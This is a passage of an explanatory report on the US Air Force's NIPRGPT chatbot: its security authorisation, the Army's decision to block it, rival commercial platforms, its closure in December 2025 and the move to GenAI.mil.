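The department made its case in the FAQ, which it cleared for release on 8 July 2025, 13 days after Waterman (2025) reported the block in *Army Blocks Air Force’s AI Program Over Data Security Concerns*. The FAQ does not mention the Army, but the department wrote it for IT leaders as well as ordinary users, so it may have been partly a reply.

Its main claim was that NIPRGPT had an Authority to Operate (ATO), a formal decision by a responsible official that a system's security risk is acceptable. To get one, a team typically puts in place a long list of security controls, such as encrypting stored files, and collects proof of each. Assessors check the proof, and the official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The Department of the Air Force wrote that NIPRGPT met the standards for a national security system, which are stricter than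 those for ordinary government IT, and that independent assessors had checked this. Staff could therefore use it for "operational purposes". That goes further than the Tradewinds listing, which called NIPRGPT only an experiment.

The department authorised NIPRGPT at Impact Level 5 (IL5). The Pentagon uses impact levels to rate cloud services by how sensitive the data they hold may be, and Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, describes IL5 as the highest level for sensitive unclassified data. Users could enter controlled unclassified information (CUI), but the department prohibited:

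- classified information
- export-controlled data
- information protected by the Privacy Act
- personally identifiable information
- protected health information

For example, a maintenance officer could upload a repair schedule marked as CUI only after removing the mechanics' names and phone numbers, and could not upload export-controlled drawings of an aircraft part.

The Pentagon's red team had attacked NIPRGPT's infrastructure as well as its models. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's shared IT, provided an intrusion-detection service. Automated sensors monitored the logs, and the government could inspect or seize anything users stored.

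The FAQ is the department's description of its own system, and the department treats most of the supporting detail as controlled information, so outsiders can't tell what the red team found or whether the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) fixed it. The department also did not say when it granted the ATO, so the FAQ is better evidence of NIPRGPT's security in July 2025 than of what the Army had seen in April.

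### The Army's objections

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, gave the fullest explanation in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI*. He said the ban was not "pejorative" and that NIPRGPT was not the only tool affected. NIPRGPT was "great for training", he said, but its security posture "wasn't where we felt comfortable", especially for personal information and, "in a couple of instances", sensitive contract data. Contract data can include a supplier's confidential prices, which would be valuable to a competitor.

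Garciga did not identify a missing security control or say that any data had leaked. It is also unclear whether the "instances" were cases where someone had entered contract data or just uses that worried him.

His point about personal information is puzzling, because NIPRGPT's rules already barred users from entering it. Perhaps the Army did not trust a written rule to stop people, which would be reasonable, since someone who pastes in a long email chain may not notice a Social Security number near the bottom. Or perhaps the Army wanted a tool for personnel work, which NIPRGPT's rules largely prohibited. The Army's showcase for its own platform was updating 300,000 personnel descriptions, which gives the second explanation some support.

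Gabriel Chiulli, chief technology officer of the Army's Enterprise Cloud Management Agency, emphasised governance when he discussed the block with Air & Space Forces Magazine. He said it was part of a move from experimenting with AI to using it in "a production state", meaning everyday work that people rely on. The Army wanted guardrails for "how we're doing AI for real". By that standard, the Army could have blocked NIPRGPT even if it worked well as an experiment.

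Garciga also wanted AI tools to meet the Army's duties to keep records and to answer public requests for government documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In an August 2025 policy, the US Army (2025) required system owners to capture prompts and AI-generated content as potential records, decide which ones qualify as official, and document how they decided. NIPRGPT logged every interaction, but someone still has to decide that a chat about contract requirements must be kept for years, while a chat about a retirement party can be deleted. The Army issued this policy after the April block, so NIPRGPT can't have violated it at the time, although the underlying duties were older.

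### How one service can refuse another's system

NIPRGPT's ATO did not require the Army to let its soldiers use the chatbot. The official who grants an ATO accepts a risk for one organisation, and the Army's own officials are responsible for Army networks and data. Pentagon policy encourages the services to reuse each other's security tests rather than repeat months of work, a practice known as reciprocity, but each service still decides for itself whether to accept the risk.

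If an Army purchasing office put a company's confidential bid into NIPRGPT and a rival obtained it, the bidder would complain to the Army, even though an Air Force official had approved the system. Two officials can read the same test results and reasonably disagree, particularly if their staff would use the tool for different work.

In June 2024, less than three weeks after NIPRGPT opened, the US Army (2024) discouraged its commands from banning generative AI tools and told them to weigh the benefits against the risks. Blocking NIPRGPT seems to conflict with that advice, unless the Army meant that commands should not ban the technology as a whole. By the time of the block, the Army also had an alternative almost ready.

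### The Army's own platform

That alternative was the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, and reports differ on whether it launched before or after the block. Breaking Defense wrote that officials blocked NIPRGPT after the Workspace went online in May 2025, but Garciga said in the same article that the Army made its decision in April. Air & Space Forces Magazine also dates the block to April. The Army announced the Workspace on 15 May, so the block probably came about a month before the public launch. Some Army staff were already using the Workspace by then, which may explain why the reports differ.

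The Workspace is a version of Nicolas Chaillan's Ask Sage, and the Army had approved it for CUI. The Army used it to write its own launch announcement, *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025). Staff could use it free for 30 days. After that, Garciga's office paid for a limited supply of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and staff's organisations had to buy any more they needed. The contract let the Army place up to $49 million in orders over five years.

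NIPRGPT was free and would have competed with a platform that Army units had to pay for. This may have made the Army more willing to block it, but no official has said so, and there is no public evidence that Ask Sage had any part in the decision. The security concerns are also a plausible reason on their own.

Garciga also said there was no need to spend taxpayers' money on reinventing technology that companies had already made secure. This argument fits the Army's behaviour less well, because the Army had built its own chatbot, CamoGPT, and did not close it when the Workspace arrived. A spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out*, from January 2026, that CamoGPT had gone back to being a research platform. The Army evidently saw some value in government-built tools, at least for research.

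### Was the Air Force duplicating commercial products?

Some AI companies complained more broadly that the Air Force was wasting money building something it could buy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which did not name the companies.

Chaillan made a similar argument in the Nextgov commentary *AI.gov* (2025), though he was criticising a chatbot planned by the General Services Administration and did not mention NIPRGPT. He argued that tools built inside government usually have fewer features than commercial ones, improve more slowly and often cost more once maintenance is included. He said they also discourage companies from spending millions on security approvals, because a company that gets approved may then have to compete with its own customer. He added that staff who dislike the official tool will use an unauthorised one, which puts data at risk.

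Chaillan also wrote that federal purchasing rules require agencies to buy commercial products rather than develop their own. This overstates the rule, which applies only when commercial products are available and meet the agency's needs. The dispute was over whether any product met the Air Force's needs in 2024.

Chaillan had a lot of money at stake. His company, Ask Sage, held the Army contract, and in November 2025 he announced its sale to the defence contractor BigBear.ai for $250 million, according to Hunterbrook's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?*. (Hunterbrook also has a financial interest, since an affiliate had bet against BigBear's shares.) The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil 29 days after news of the acquisition. When it later announced it was adding ChatGPT and Grok to the platform, Chaillan called the move "stupid, wasteful and moronic". GenAI.mil offers commercial models,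 roughly what he had told the government to buy, but it also gives staff free access to something very similar to Ask Sage.

AFRL responded that NIPRGPT was a temporary bridge. According to MeriTalk, Amanda Bullock, the laboratory's AI lead, said in November 2024 that her team did not expect the department to keep it long term. The department's actions mostly support this. AFRL sent users who wanted more features to commercial suppliers, and in June 2025 the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center (2025), which buys and maintains much of the service's equipment, asked companies about AI that could work inside the department's Microsoft Office software.

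AFRL's answer was more convincing in 2024 than in 2025. When NIPRGPT opened, few commercial chatbots were approved to handle CUI. By May 2025 the Army was using an approved one, and that summer the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office extended the Workspace to other parts of the Defense Department, according to a company press release carried by the National Law Review. The same office had recommended expanding NIPRGPT only months earlier. The Air Force could presumably have bought Ask Sage too, but would have had to pay for its staff to use it.

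The department does not seem to have released the total cost of NIPRGPT, which makes the charge of waste harder to judge. The main contractor's name isn't public either, but one smaller contract is. In July 2025 the department hired Arize AI, a Californian company, to improve NIPRGPT for about $1.2 million a year, according to the company's announcement, *Arize’s AI and agent engineering tools* (2025). Arize was to automate the writing of prompts and add a way to score the chatbot's answers for quality and safety while people used it. So more than a year after the launch, the department was still paying to develop this kind of measurement. The contract ran to July 2026, which suggests that the department did not expect to close NIPRGPT in December 2025.

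### Three weeks to move out

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. Later that month, DefenseScoop obtained a memo in which the Department of the Air Force's Chief Data and AI Office (DAF CDAO) told staff that NIPRGPT would close on 31 December "upon the conclusion of the current contract". The department had planned to close it in 2026. Staff were to move their work to GenAI.mil or another approved system.

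The end of the contract explains the date of the shutdown better than the decision itself. The department could presumably have extended the contract or signed a new one if it had wanted to keep NIPRGPT until 2026. But with GenAI.mil available, it would have been paying for a second chatbot with much the same purpose. The closure also fits AFRL's repeated statements that NIPRGPT would give way to commercial tools. GenAI.mil was not a full replacement on its first day, however. The DAF CDAO acknowledged in the memo that GenAI.mil "may not meet every specific need" and promised to look for gaps.

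Users had 22 days, including Christmas, between GenAI.mil's launch and NIPRGPT's closure. Chat histories and workspaces would become unavailable, and uploaded files would not move to GenAI.mil automatically. The DAF CDAO told users to "export or reconstitute" any important material that existed only in NIPRGPT and store it in an official repository. The department gave them no export tool, so they probably had to copy chats by hand.

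The office assumed that official products, such as memos and slides, were already in the department's repositories, so the loss of those should have been small. The heaviest users had more to lose. A logistics officer, for example, might have spent a year filling a workspace with 60 regulations and refining the prompts that got good answers from them. The officer could probably find the regulations again but would have to load them into another system, and would lose any prompts not copied out. The short notice was hardest on people who had followed AFRL's advice to build this kind of personal collection.

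In December, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department was "finalizing" a plan for the stored data and would follow its policies on records and cybersecurity. There seems to be no later public account of whether the department deleted the data, archived it or kept some of it for research. More than 700,000 people had used the chatbot, so some chats may well have contained decisions that the government is supposed to preserve. Garciga had raised this problem about records, although there is no evidence that the department broke any rule.

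### GenAI.mil in 2026

The Air Force and Space Force formally adopted GenAI.mil early in 2026. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced on X that the services were "phasing out legacy AI systems", including NIPRGPT (Perez, MeriTalk). The Army, Navy and Marine Corps had also adopted the platform by 9 February, according to *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* (Harper, 2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine overstated the change when it called GenAI.mil the only approved AI platform, since the Army had said less than two weeks earlier that it was keeping both CamoGPT and the Workspace.

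GenAI.mil grew much faster than NIPRGPT. It passed one million users within about two months and had almost 1.7 million by the start of July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). That is nearly half of the Defense Department's workforce. NIPRGPT took about 18 months to reach 700,000 users. But GenAI.mil was open to the whole department from the start, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other leaders pushed staff to use it, so the difference is weak evidence of which chatbot people preferred.

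When Emil Michael gave the figure of 80,000 users, he was more likely describing the Pentagon's AI users before GenAI.mil than the platform's own users at launch. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* gives it as the launch figure and reports that growth took off after the Pentagon added Gemini, but Gemini was on the platform from the first day. Either way, the figure is unrelated to the 80,000 people who had tried NIPRGPT by September 2024. The Next Web also calls the 1.5 million "daily" users, while other outlets reported only that 1.5 million people used the platform, which is more believable.

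For most of its first nine months, GenAI.mil offered less choice than officials had promised. The Pentagon announced in February that it would add ChatGPT, and in mid-June OpenAI expected it to arrive in "early July", according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). ChatGPT went live on 31 August after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). The delay of more than six months lends some support to AFRL's argument that the military needed something to use while commercial products went through approval.

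Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was added at the same time as ChatGPT. Perez and Air & Space Forces Magazine had both written months earlier that xAI's tools were already on the platform, possibly because they mistook an announcement for a launch. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (2026), a notice dated 1 September, supports the August date. Both models are cleared for IL5, the same level as NIPRGPT. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT lets staff upload files and organise their work into projects, which should suit people who used NIPRGPT's workspaces.

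GenAI.mil still lacked Anthropic's Claude, which reportedly ran on NIPRGPT. The Pentagon had planned to add it, but Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. It then designated the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in late August 2026 a federal judge ruled the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless", as Vincent reported.
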